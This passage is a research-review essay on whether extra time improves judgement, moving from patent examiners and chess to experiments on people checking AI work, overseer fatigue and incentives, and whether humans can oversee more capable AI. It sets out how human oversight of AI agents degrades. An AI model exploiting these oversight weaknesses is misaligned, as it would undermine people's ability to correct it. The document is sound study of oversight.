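Promoted examiners have more experience as well as less time, but the two effects can be separated because some examiners wait longer than others for promotion. When Frakes and Wasserman controlled for experience in two-year bands, the rise in the grant rate between GS-7 and GS-14 shrank from 19 to 11 points. They also followed examiners year by year within each grade from GS-12 upwards. The grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell gradually. By examiners' ninth year at GS-14, it was about seven points lower than when they arrived. Experience alone seems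 to make examiners better at finding grounds for refusal. Higher pay is an unlikely explanation for the jumps, because examiners also get raises within a grade, where the grant rate eventually falls.

Less supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Junior examiners need a senior colleague to sign off their decisions, while the last two promotions in the table let them sign some or all of their own. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal supervision rules, but supervisors may have checked trusted staff less closely. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell most consistently, which they think points to a shortage of time rather than less effort overall. I don't find this a strong reply, since examiners who wanted to do less work would probably also cut back first on obviousness rejections, which take the most work.

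### Drug patents and the cost of more time

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) used a better measure of mistakes by checking whether the European Patent Office refused drug patents that the American office granted. About 86 per cent of the US drug patents in the data had a twin, an application for the same invention in Europe. The European office applies similar standards but spends more time on each application and examines in teams, so an American grant was more likely to be an error if the European office refused the twin.

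The researchers expected time to matter most for "secondary" patents, which cover features of a drug such as its dosage or how patients take it. An examiner can search for an active ingredient by its chemical structure, but deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious takes a broader search and subtler judgement.

The share of an examiner's secondary patents whose European counterparts succeeded was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before. The share averaged 86 per cent. For patents on active ingredients, the fall was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Extra time probably adds little once a search has found most of what there is to find.

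This time the researchers knew the exact date of each promotion. The European success rate was steady before promotion, dropped at promotion, stayed low for several quarters and then slowly recovered, even though the hours stayed short. Examiners may have learned to work within the new limit, in which case the lasting harm from lost time is smaller than the immediate harm. Or they may have relaxed for a few months after being promoted.

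A reform in February 2010 helps separate these explanations, because it gave every examiner two more hours per application without promoting anyone. Frakes and Wasserman found that the European success rate of secondary patents then rose, while that of active-ingredient patents did not change. Something else might have affected secondary patents around the same time, but post-promotion slackness can't explain the rise. Together with the promotion results, this is good evidence that the examiners were short of time and that extra time made them more accurate.

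The legal scholar Mark Lemley has argued that the extra accuracy may not be worth paying for, because so few patents reach court that it may be cheaper to let judges deal with the bad ones. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by estimating the effects of giving examiners 50 per cent more time for one year's roughly 23,400 secondary drug applications.

The extra hours would cost about $20 million. Examiners would grant fewer and, on average, sounder patents, which would save an estimated $32 million in lawsuits. The 95 per cent confidence interval for those savings runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so the savings on lawsuits alone might not cover the cost.

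The effect on drug prices is much larger. A secondary patent can keep cheap generic copies off the market after the main patent expires. Frakes and Wasserman simulated the loss of 12.8 per cent of secondary patents, the share they estimated the extra time would eliminate, and found that the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. Litigation would have removed 68 per cent of that delay anyway, which leaves 52 days. Across about 119 newly approved drugs a year, that is almost 17 years of earlier competition, worth $3.9 billion to buyers in today's money. Most of that money would otherwise have gone to manufacturers. The net gain from people getting drugs they would have gone without is only about $90 million.

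Lower profits could also discourage companies from developing new drugs. The reform might prevent between 0.15 and 1.1 new drugs, depending on how strongly companies respond. For the loss to cancel out the gain to buyers, each missing drug would have to be worth $3.5 billion after research costs at the upper figure, or $26 billion at the lower one. Frakes and Wasserman don't conclude whether the gain outweighs the loss, because economists disagree about how strongly companies would respond and how much the drugs would be worth.

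### Why faster chess moves are better on average

Professional chess seems to contradict the patent studies. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 tournament games between players rated at least 2,500, which is grandmaster strength. It excluded each player's first fifteen moves, since professionals often play those from memory, and used Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human, to find the best move in every later position.

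*Complex decisions* (2026), an announcement from LMU Munich, reports that in classical games, where each player has at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the best one.

Players may think longer about harder positions, which could explain the drop. Sunde and colleagues therefore compared moves by the same player in the same game and tried to allow for difficulty. They measured complexity by counting how many positions the program had to examine to look 22 moves ahead. They also measured how much better the best move was than the second best, since a small gap makes the best move harder to pick out. With these controls, and another for the time left on the clock, the drop shrank only to 1.8 points per minute. In blitz games, where players have only a few minutes each, it was about 0.9 points per second.

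A position can also be easy for a computer but hard for a person, so Sunde and colleagues repeated the analysis with Maia, a program trained on human games to predict people's moves, and found the same pattern. Uwe Sunde told the university that when measurable difficulty stays constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions".

The study's explanation for this pattern in the data is that slow moves reveal a difficulty the controls don't capture. A player who sees the right plan moves at once, but one who hasn't found it keeps looking and may still not have found it ten minutes later. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that players should hurry.

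Suppose a chess player faces two kinds of position that a chess program rates as equally complex. In positions the player understands, the chance of finding the best move is 90 per cent after a minute, and more thought doesn't improve it. In confusing positions, the chance is 30 per cent after one minute and 50 per cent after ten. A sensible player therefore spends one minute on the first kind and ten on the second. The player's fast moves are then right 90 per cent of the time and the slow moves only 50 per cent, even though the extra nine minutes raised accuracy on the confusing positions by 20 percentage points. If the player had to make every move within a minute, that gain would be lost.

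Both findings can be true because chess players choose how long to think about each move, and take longer when they are unsure, whereas the Patent Office sets examiners' hours. A promotion changes those hours without making the next application harder or easier.

### When the clock forces a chess player's hand

Chess players also do worse when somebody else cuts their time. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters playing the same opponents in slow games, with an average of three minutes per move, and in blitz games, with 7.5 seconds. A computer measured how much each move worsened the player's position relative to the best available move. The average loss rose from 0.20 of a pawn per move in slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

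Vidulich and Tsang then looked at eleven world championship matches, in which players sometimes chose to move fast and sometimes had to. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and received more time after that. From move 21, the first they could analyse, moves that took less than a minute generally had smaller errors than slower ones, consistent with the results of Sunde and colleagues. But on moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline, errors on fast moves rose sharply and fast moves became worse than slow ones. After the deadline, players slowed down and made smaller errors.

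Players made the fewest errors on fast moves, but those errors tended to be large, often worth more than a pawn. Errors were smaller on slow moves, though more frequent. Judging players only by how often they erred would therefore miss part of how thinking time helps them.

Moxley and colleagues tested extra thinking more directly, in a laboratory experiment that Vidulich and Tsang describe. Chess players had five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. Their final choices were better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. In those positions, the stronger players kept their first idea only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent in easy ones. Reflection helped these players much more than it helped people answering the trick questions in the two-answer experiments, where most wrong first answers stayed wrong. Chess players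 can check an idea by working out how the opponent would reply, and they have years of practice at doing so.

Managers of human AI overseers could make the same mistake. Their records may well show that the longest reviews contain the most errors, but imposing a time limit in response would take time away from the cases that confused reviewers most. It would be more sensible to get a second opinion on cases that take a long time to review, and to let reviewers use the time they save on clear cases for confusing ones.

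### What carries over to AI oversight

The patent results apply most directly where an AI's action goes ahead unless a reviewer objects. Reviewers who behave like the patent examiners will find fewer reasons to object when they have less time, so they will approve more. Changing the default would help. For instance, software could halt an agent until someone gives a reason for approving its next step. A shortage of time would then cause delays instead of unexamined approvals, unless a quota pushed reviewers to write something quickly and move on.

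Patent offices can also correct some of their mistakes later, and courts can cancel a bad patent. In the drug study, litigation would have achieved about two thirds of the earlier expiry that better examination could provide. People can likewise reverse some of an AI agent's actions, such as a change to a document, but they can't recall a confidential file once the agent has sent it to the wrong person.

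The biggest difference is that a patent application changes only when the applicant amends it, while an AI agent may keep working during the review. Spending ten more hours on a patent application therefore adds ten hours of salary and some delay. But if an agent takes 60 actions an hour, a reviewer who spends an extra hour on one suspicious action will then have 60 new actions to check, some of which may depend on the suspicious one.

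## Does extra time help people catch errors made by AI?

In some experiments, people given more time reject more of an AI's wrong answers, while in others they only take longer. Unlike patent examiners and chess players, who have to reach their own verdict, people checking an AI's work start with its answer, which is usually right. This makes it easy to fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

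### What an overseer needs besides time

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many of them rechecked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. Doubling the time would have made rechecking everything more bearable, but they would still have had to work out what kinds of mistake this AI tended to make.

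Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work by Sterz and others to list what makes an overseer effective: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, a fit state of mind and the intention to do the job properly. Knowledge includes both access to the evidence and the skill to interpret it.

Extra time can partly make up for a lack of access. An overseer with a spare hour can open the agent's log or rerun a test, but can't recover a record the software never kept. Time can also partly make up for a lack of authority, because a junior reviewer can use the hour to find a manager who can stop the agent, as long as the agent waits. A lack of skill is harder to make up for, though a reviewer can use the time to look up an unfamiliar function.

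A tired reviewer needs rest, which takes clock time but adds no thinking time, and another hour of reviewing would tire them more. A reviewer with no motive to look for errors won't benefit from a later deadline because they will finish early.

### Longer with a wrong answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a course from ten facts, such as study hours and past failures. They told the workers that an AI adviser was 85 per cent accurate. The workers then made 36 predictions with the AI's answer in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each and couldn't move on early. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

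Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25. They rejected the AI's other predictions about 10 per cent of the time with either limit, so the extra time didn't just make them more likely to reject any prediction. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of 15 more seconds is about 2 to 27 percentage points.

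Rastogi and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. In a simplified form of their model, a reviewer combines two sources:

odds that the AI is right = odds from the reviewer's own evidence × (odds from the AI's recommendation)^β

If an AI adviser is right 85 per cent of the time, its recommendation should count as odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of its answer. Suppose a quick look at the student's record favours the opposite answer by 3 to 1. With β at 1, the reviewer still sides with the AI, by 1.9 to 1. A longer look might strengthen the contrary evidence to 8 to 1, and the reviewer would then reject the AI's answer. Anchoring means that β is above 1. If β is 2, the recommendation counts as 5.7 squared, or about 32 to 1, and the reviewer needs far more evidence, and so more time, to overcome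 it.

Under the model, some of the apparent bias also seems reasonable. After the reversals, the AI's predictions were right only 58 per cent of the time, which justifies odds of 1.4 to 1. Participants who trusted the AI too much may simply have believed what the researchers told them.

In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some groups 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This time people could see three facts that the AI couldn't. The table covers the cases where the AI had low confidence and was wrong.

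| Group | Time for these cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown, same time for every case | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's answer shown, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI's answer shown, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |

When the AI was wrong, giving people 25 seconds instead of 18 raised their accuracy by about one percentage point. Showing them the AI's confidence, which also explained why they had longer, added another six points. The experiment can't separate the effect of that explanation from the effect of knowing that the AI was unsure. Hiding the AI's answer raised accuracy by 24 points with no change in time. Across all cases, though, every group scored between 61 and 62 per cent, because seeing the AI's answer helped people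 when it was right.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested a slower task. They asked 316 people to choose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of rules on the screen. For each puzzle, some participants saw a 60-second countdown, which they could overrun. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a weaker but acceptable one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Some people saw the recommendation at once, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

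| | AI's answer first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed flawed advice, no countdown | 41% | 36% |
| Followed flawed advice, countdown | 59% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, no countdown | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, countdown | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accuracy, no countdown | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy, countdown | 74% | 76% |

Among people who saw the AI's answer first, those without a countdown followed flawed advice much less often than those with one. Their accuracy was only three points higher, partly because most of the advice was good. They still followed two in five of the AI's flawed answers, although the screen showed everything they needed to check them.

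In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. After working with the countdown, they kept roughly the same pace without it. Reviewers may likewise keep working at the old speed after an employer relaxes a deadline.

### Mixed results from newer experiments

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that time pressure made pathology experts rely more on an AI. In the study, 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate shown. They had a time limit for half the images.

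The AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimate did. A time limit increased the AI's influence, but the experts' own estimates still had slightly more. In about 7 per cent of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate for an incorrect one from the AI. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people trick questions like the one about the drill and the hammer and let them consult a chatbot, which had been secretly instructed to get some answers wrong. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they answered incorrectly.

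PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a second experiment in which half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no such limit. Shaw and Nave report that the faulty chatbot reduced accuracy in both groups. Removing the time limit therefore did not protect people from the chatbot's errors.

People can also take longer without getting better at resisting bad advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed imaginary creatures from X-rays, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Johnson told 28 of them that the disease was life-threatening and offered them a bonus of £4.50 for accuracy instead of £1.50. With AI support, this group took longer to decide than the other 24, but they were no more accurate and followed more of the AI's wrong advice.

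Among people with less at stake, those who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The odds roughly tripled for each standard deviation of extra time. But longer decisions were also associated with rejecting good advice. With more at stake, the link between time and resisting wrong advice disappeared. Multiplying Johnson's two odds ratios, 3.09 and 0.32, gives 0.99, where 1 means no relationship. Participants chose how long to take, so slow decisions may just reflect confusing X-rays, as slow moves in chess reflect confusing positions.

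The timing of the extra time may also matter. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as established that time pressure increases reliance on AI, and validates a new measure of reliance by giving 40 programmers either one hour or four. Yet Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing its advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) also describes people switching to the AI's answer more often when they had longer to decide, possibly in the same experiment. People can form their own view if they have time before the advice arrives, but more time afterwards can also let them talk themselves out of it.

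### Where programmers' checks went wrong

In these experiments people check one short answer at a time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of AI agents. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were rushed, when the stakes seemed low, when the task didn't interest them or when the AI had been doing well. One called checking less "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. More time would stop people being rushed, but it wouldn't remove the other reasons.

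Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could inspect the code, test it and question the agent, and they decided when to move on. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. On 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

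In one defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table breaks down the 43 failures by how far each participant got.

| How far the participant got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
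| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

Over half the failures came from people who checked without working out what might be wrong. Spending longer rerunning the same example would not have helped them. Skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people.

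Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't mean they would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent another five minutes. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, and participants who already suspected a defect had a reason to stay longer.

People became more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obviously failed task, but 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

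### The cost of looking for rare errors

Overseers who relax after a run of good work by the AI can be acting rationally. In a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, overseers become more expensive to motivate as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general version.

Suppose an AI makes an error in a fraction p of cases. A proper check catches every error but takes the reviewer effort worth $1. The employer can't see effort, so it pays a bonus of R for each correct result. A reviewer who approves everything still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by p, so it is worth p × R to the reviewer. The reviewer will therefore check only if R is at least $1/p.

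If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, a $10 bonus is enough. At one error in a hundred the bonus has to be $100, and at one in a thousand it has to be $1,000, paid on nearly every case. Yin and colleagues prove that the bonus must also grow as errors become rarer when checks are imperfect and effort can vary. More complicated payment rules can slow the growth, but the cost of any rule based only on accuracy still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

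Allowing more time doesn't change p × R. It might make checking slightly less of a strain, but a reviewer who gains nothing by checking will leave the extra minutes unused. Even of the 47 people whom Rastogi and colleagues required to wait until time ran out, only 15 said they frequently used all the time they had.

The model leaves out professional pride, and it doesn't allow fines. A surgeon who could lose a licence over one missed error has a strong reason to check even when errors are rare, so the model fits paid reviewers of routine work better. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, employers could delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to look for errors.

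### How oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. A person using an agent has to finish a job and also judge each action the agent asks permission to take. The requests keep coming and most are harmless, so people stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent also does the work that used to keep the person in practice, so they gradually lose the skill to tell good work from bad.

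Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train later models on users' approvals, they will reward whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

More time per request would relieve the overload but do little for fading skills, and fatigue would get worse if an employer filled the extra time with more requests. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks someone to authorise one action in a plan that is still unfolding, which is harder to keep track of.

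The case for fatigue is stronger than the case for permanent decline. Some of the evidence cited for decline comes from developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, neither of which measures whether overseers miss more errors after a year in the job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers improved over a single session, fixing 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. About nine in ten did some extra checking in both rounds, but they recognised far more of the defects in the second. Practice or easier tasks may explain part of the gain, though it remained after an adjustment for differences between tasks.

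### When the AI keeps arguing

In the odds model, extra time helps because the reviewer gathers more evidence while the weight of the AI's recommendation stays the same. If the AI also supplies arguments, that weight grows too. A judge who spends another ten minutes reading a mistaken AI's case, with nothing to check it against, is in the same position as the auditor studying forged accounts. The judge is more likely to be misled if they treat five arguments from one AI like the testimony of five witnesses, because the arguments may all rest on the same mistake.

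*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's predictions alone with predictions accompanied by written explanations, some of them designed to persuade. People took much longer to respond to the most persuasive kind of explanation, although their times varied widely. Timing began after the full explanation had appeared, so the extra time was not spent waiting for the text. Overall accuracy did not change. People followed the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, especially when they saw only its prediction.

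The extra time therefore neither improved nor reduced these judges' accuracy. It would be most likely to reduce a judge's accuracy when the AI chooses all the evidence. A judge who can open the original files, or hear from someone arguing the other side, can spend the extra time on something the AI did not write.

### Getting people to use their time

The best-tested remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the alien experiment, this cut the share of flawed advice followed by people working against a countdown from 59 to 44 per cent. People who had no countdown but saw the AI's answer first followed flawed advice about as often as this, and they took 76 seconds per puzzle, compared with 55 for those who worked against the countdown and recorded their own judgement first.

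Swaroop and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's answer made no reliable difference to people's accuracy across all the puzzles. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, however, it raised accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent among the half of participants who relied heavily on the AI. The other half were about equally accurate either way and finished faster when they saw the AI's answer at once. Swaroop and colleagues also warn that experts who have already committed to an answer may pay too little attention to good advice.

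Answering first also means doing the work twice, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but impractical for the code an agent writes in a week. Mitchell and colleagues suggest lighter versions for agents, such as asking what assumption an approval depends on, or grouping related actions so a person can judge them together. They also recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks.

Planted errors address reviewers' motivation more directly. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of cases and paying a bonus only for catching those. In the earlier example, if one case in twenty contains a planted error, a $20 bonus makes a $1 check worthwhile. The employer pays an average of $1 per case, however rare the AI's real errors become. The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted cases, and they spend a twentieth of their time on errors somebody already knows about.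 Mitchell and colleagues would also use planted errors to test reviewers, since a reviewer who misses one may need a break or retraining before taking on more cases.

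## Can enough time make up for lower ability?

Most of the programmers who missed the refund bug would have understood it if someone had pointed it out. The overseer of a much more capable AI may face errors they couldn't understand however long they looked. People who doubt that more time would help often compare such an overseer to a chimpanzee, which wouldn't discover relativity even in a million years.

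### A chimpanzee with a million years

The comparison relies on a distinction between a mind's speed and its quality. In *FAQ*, Nick Bostrom (1998) used "weak superintelligence" for a human-like mind running faster than normal and "strong superintelligence" for one that is also better in quality. A person simulated at a thousand times normal speed would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a day, but no increase in speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. Vinge (1993) had already questioned, in *Technological Singularity*, whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

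As an argument about oversight, the objection has four premises:

1. More time gives overseers more thoughts, but not thoughts of a new kind.
2. Some minds can't reach some results with any number of the thoughts they are able to have.
3. Advanced AI may surpass people as far as people surpass chimpanzees, at least in some fields.
4. To oversee an AI's work, people have to understand the results it depends on.

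If all four are true, there are fields in which no amount of time would let people oversee the AI. The chimpanzee is good evidence that some minds have such limits, but not that people have them too or that AI will go beyond them.

The drift-diffusion formula makes the disagreement more exact. Accuracy depends on v√t, where v is the rate at which an overseer gathers useful evidence and t is the time spent, so an overseer with half the rate needs four times as long to be equally accurate. At a hundredth of the rate, a one-minute judgement takes 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work, and at a thousandth it takes more than eight working years. If v is zero, no amount of time is enough. People who use the chimpanzee argument believe that v can be zero for a human overseer, while their opponents believe that it is always above zero. Even if the opponents are right, an overseer who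 needs eight years for each decision is not much use.

### Are people past a threshold?

The usual reply is that human minds, unlike chimpanzee minds, are general enough to reach any result with enough time, notes and tools. One version of this argument uses the universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation given the right instructions and unlimited storage. Bostrom (1997) observed in *Genius dogs* that anyone of normal intelligence could act as one, with enough scrap paper and patience. Whatever an AI does is a computation, so a person could in principle work through it by hand.

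A person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to work through the computation for each token from a model with 100 billion active parameters.

Bostrom also saw that the argument applies to dogs. He imagined training twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, then simulating their brains on an enormous computer. Together they could run the program of a genius without understanding any of it, with a majority vote to correct mistakes by any dog that got bored. Similarly, an overseer who worked through an AI's calculations by hand would reach the AI's answer without knowing whether it was right.

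The physicist David Deutsch has a better argument, because it concerns understanding as well as computation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, he argues that the brain's hardware limits people only in speed and memory, and that they can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The remaining differences between minds are in software, which people can change by learning.

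The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's brain can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that any special piece of brain needed to understand them would itself be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial part could do the same job. He guesses that an ape could have a human intellect if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron.

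That example partly supports the other side, since the ape would not succeed by thinking for longer. Deutsch's improved humans also have extra memory and perhaps new brain parts. He may be right that no idea is permanently beyond people and their descendants, but an overseer facing a deadline has to decide with the brain they have now.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that human memory is finite, which limits the theories a person can entertain. Notes help by letting people store far more than they can remember, but people still can't consider much more of it at once, so someone can write down two contradictory facts a hundred pages apart and never notice. Better concepts and notation help with this. For example, children can do long division in ordinary numerals that would be very awkward in Roman numerals.

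Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This is a reason to expect limits to human understanding, but it doesn't tell us where they are, because some people understand quantum theory even though natural selection didn't design them for that either.

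To prove their case, the pessimists would need to find an idea that an AI uses successfully but that able people still can't grasp after years of study with the AI's help. An idea that merely takes a long time to learn would not be enough. The optimists would need to show that people keep improving on problems beyond their present ability, and fast enough to matter. In *Towards formalizing universality*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether there are kinds of reasoning that work "but which humans fundamentally can't understand". Nobody has settled the question, and proposals to slow an AI until weaker minds can supervise it depend on the answer.

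In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offers another way for a fast mind to overcome its limits. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he thinks a mind with an advantage only in speed could eventually create one of higher quality, and so indirectly do the tasks that mind can do. This would be a poor solution for an overseer, who would then have a second superior mind to oversee.

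### What time buys the less skilled

Experiments can't give people a million years to think, but they can show how far an hour makes up for lower skill. In *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65 per cent correctly. People who had or were studying for doctorates in other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 per cent.

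With half an hour and a search engine, these people therefore scored about nine percentage points above guessing and 31 points below the experts. The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers paid the question writers extra for questions that non-experts got wrong. The non-experts might still have learned the answers with enough time, since the experts had become experts by spending years on their subjects. But extending a deadline from ten minutes to an hour won't give an overseer skill that takes a degree to learn.

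GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 39 per cent. By late 2025 the best models scored above 90 per cent on a 198-question subset, so on questions like these the human overseer is now usually less capable than the AI.

Chess ratings make it possible to estimate how much extra time a weaker player would need to match a stronger one. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent against them. Tests of chess programs have generally found that doubling the thinking time adds about 50 to 100 points, with smaller gains when the program already has plenty of time. If a person gained 70 points per doubling, a club player rated 700 points below a grandmaster would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times as long, to play equally well. If the grandmaster took three minutes a move, the club player would need 51 hours a move, or about a working year for a game of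 40 moves. This estimate is generous to the club player, since it assumes that the gains never shrink and the player never tires.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured a similar exchange rate for programs that play Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. A program trained with a tenth of the computing power could play equally well if it used about fifteen times as much to choose its moves. Games suit this kind of exchange because the rules determine what each move leads to. A weak player learns something reliable from each extra move they examine, unlike someone who reads more web pages about a branch of chemistry they don't understand.

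People once had an advantage over AI when both had plenty of time. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

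Those agents ran on models from 2024, which developers have long since surpassed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so at least in this case, 167 years of human effort had not been enough.

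### Checking without producing

An overseer only has to check the AI's work, and some work is far easier to check than to produce. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in a few minutes, without knowing how Cole found them.

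Alpöge's proof takes this much further. He released it in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but there are too many steps.

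This proof had 17 million lines. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 17,000 hours, or eight and a half working years, to finish it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in about 28 minutes. The day after the release, the communities for Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

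The communities first confirmed that the files compiled without errors, which dozens of people did independently. They then ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, in case one had a fault. Two of the checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

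Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI found the proof. But anyone with a large enough computer can run the same programs, so nobody has to trust Claude about the result.

The communities needed human judgement mainly to confirm that the theorem was the right one. The formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. This takes about two lines in Lean, though the reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. People had written and vetted the statement well before the proof existed, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months earlier. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

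A small mistake in a formal statement can change its meaning completely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers is false, because 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ.

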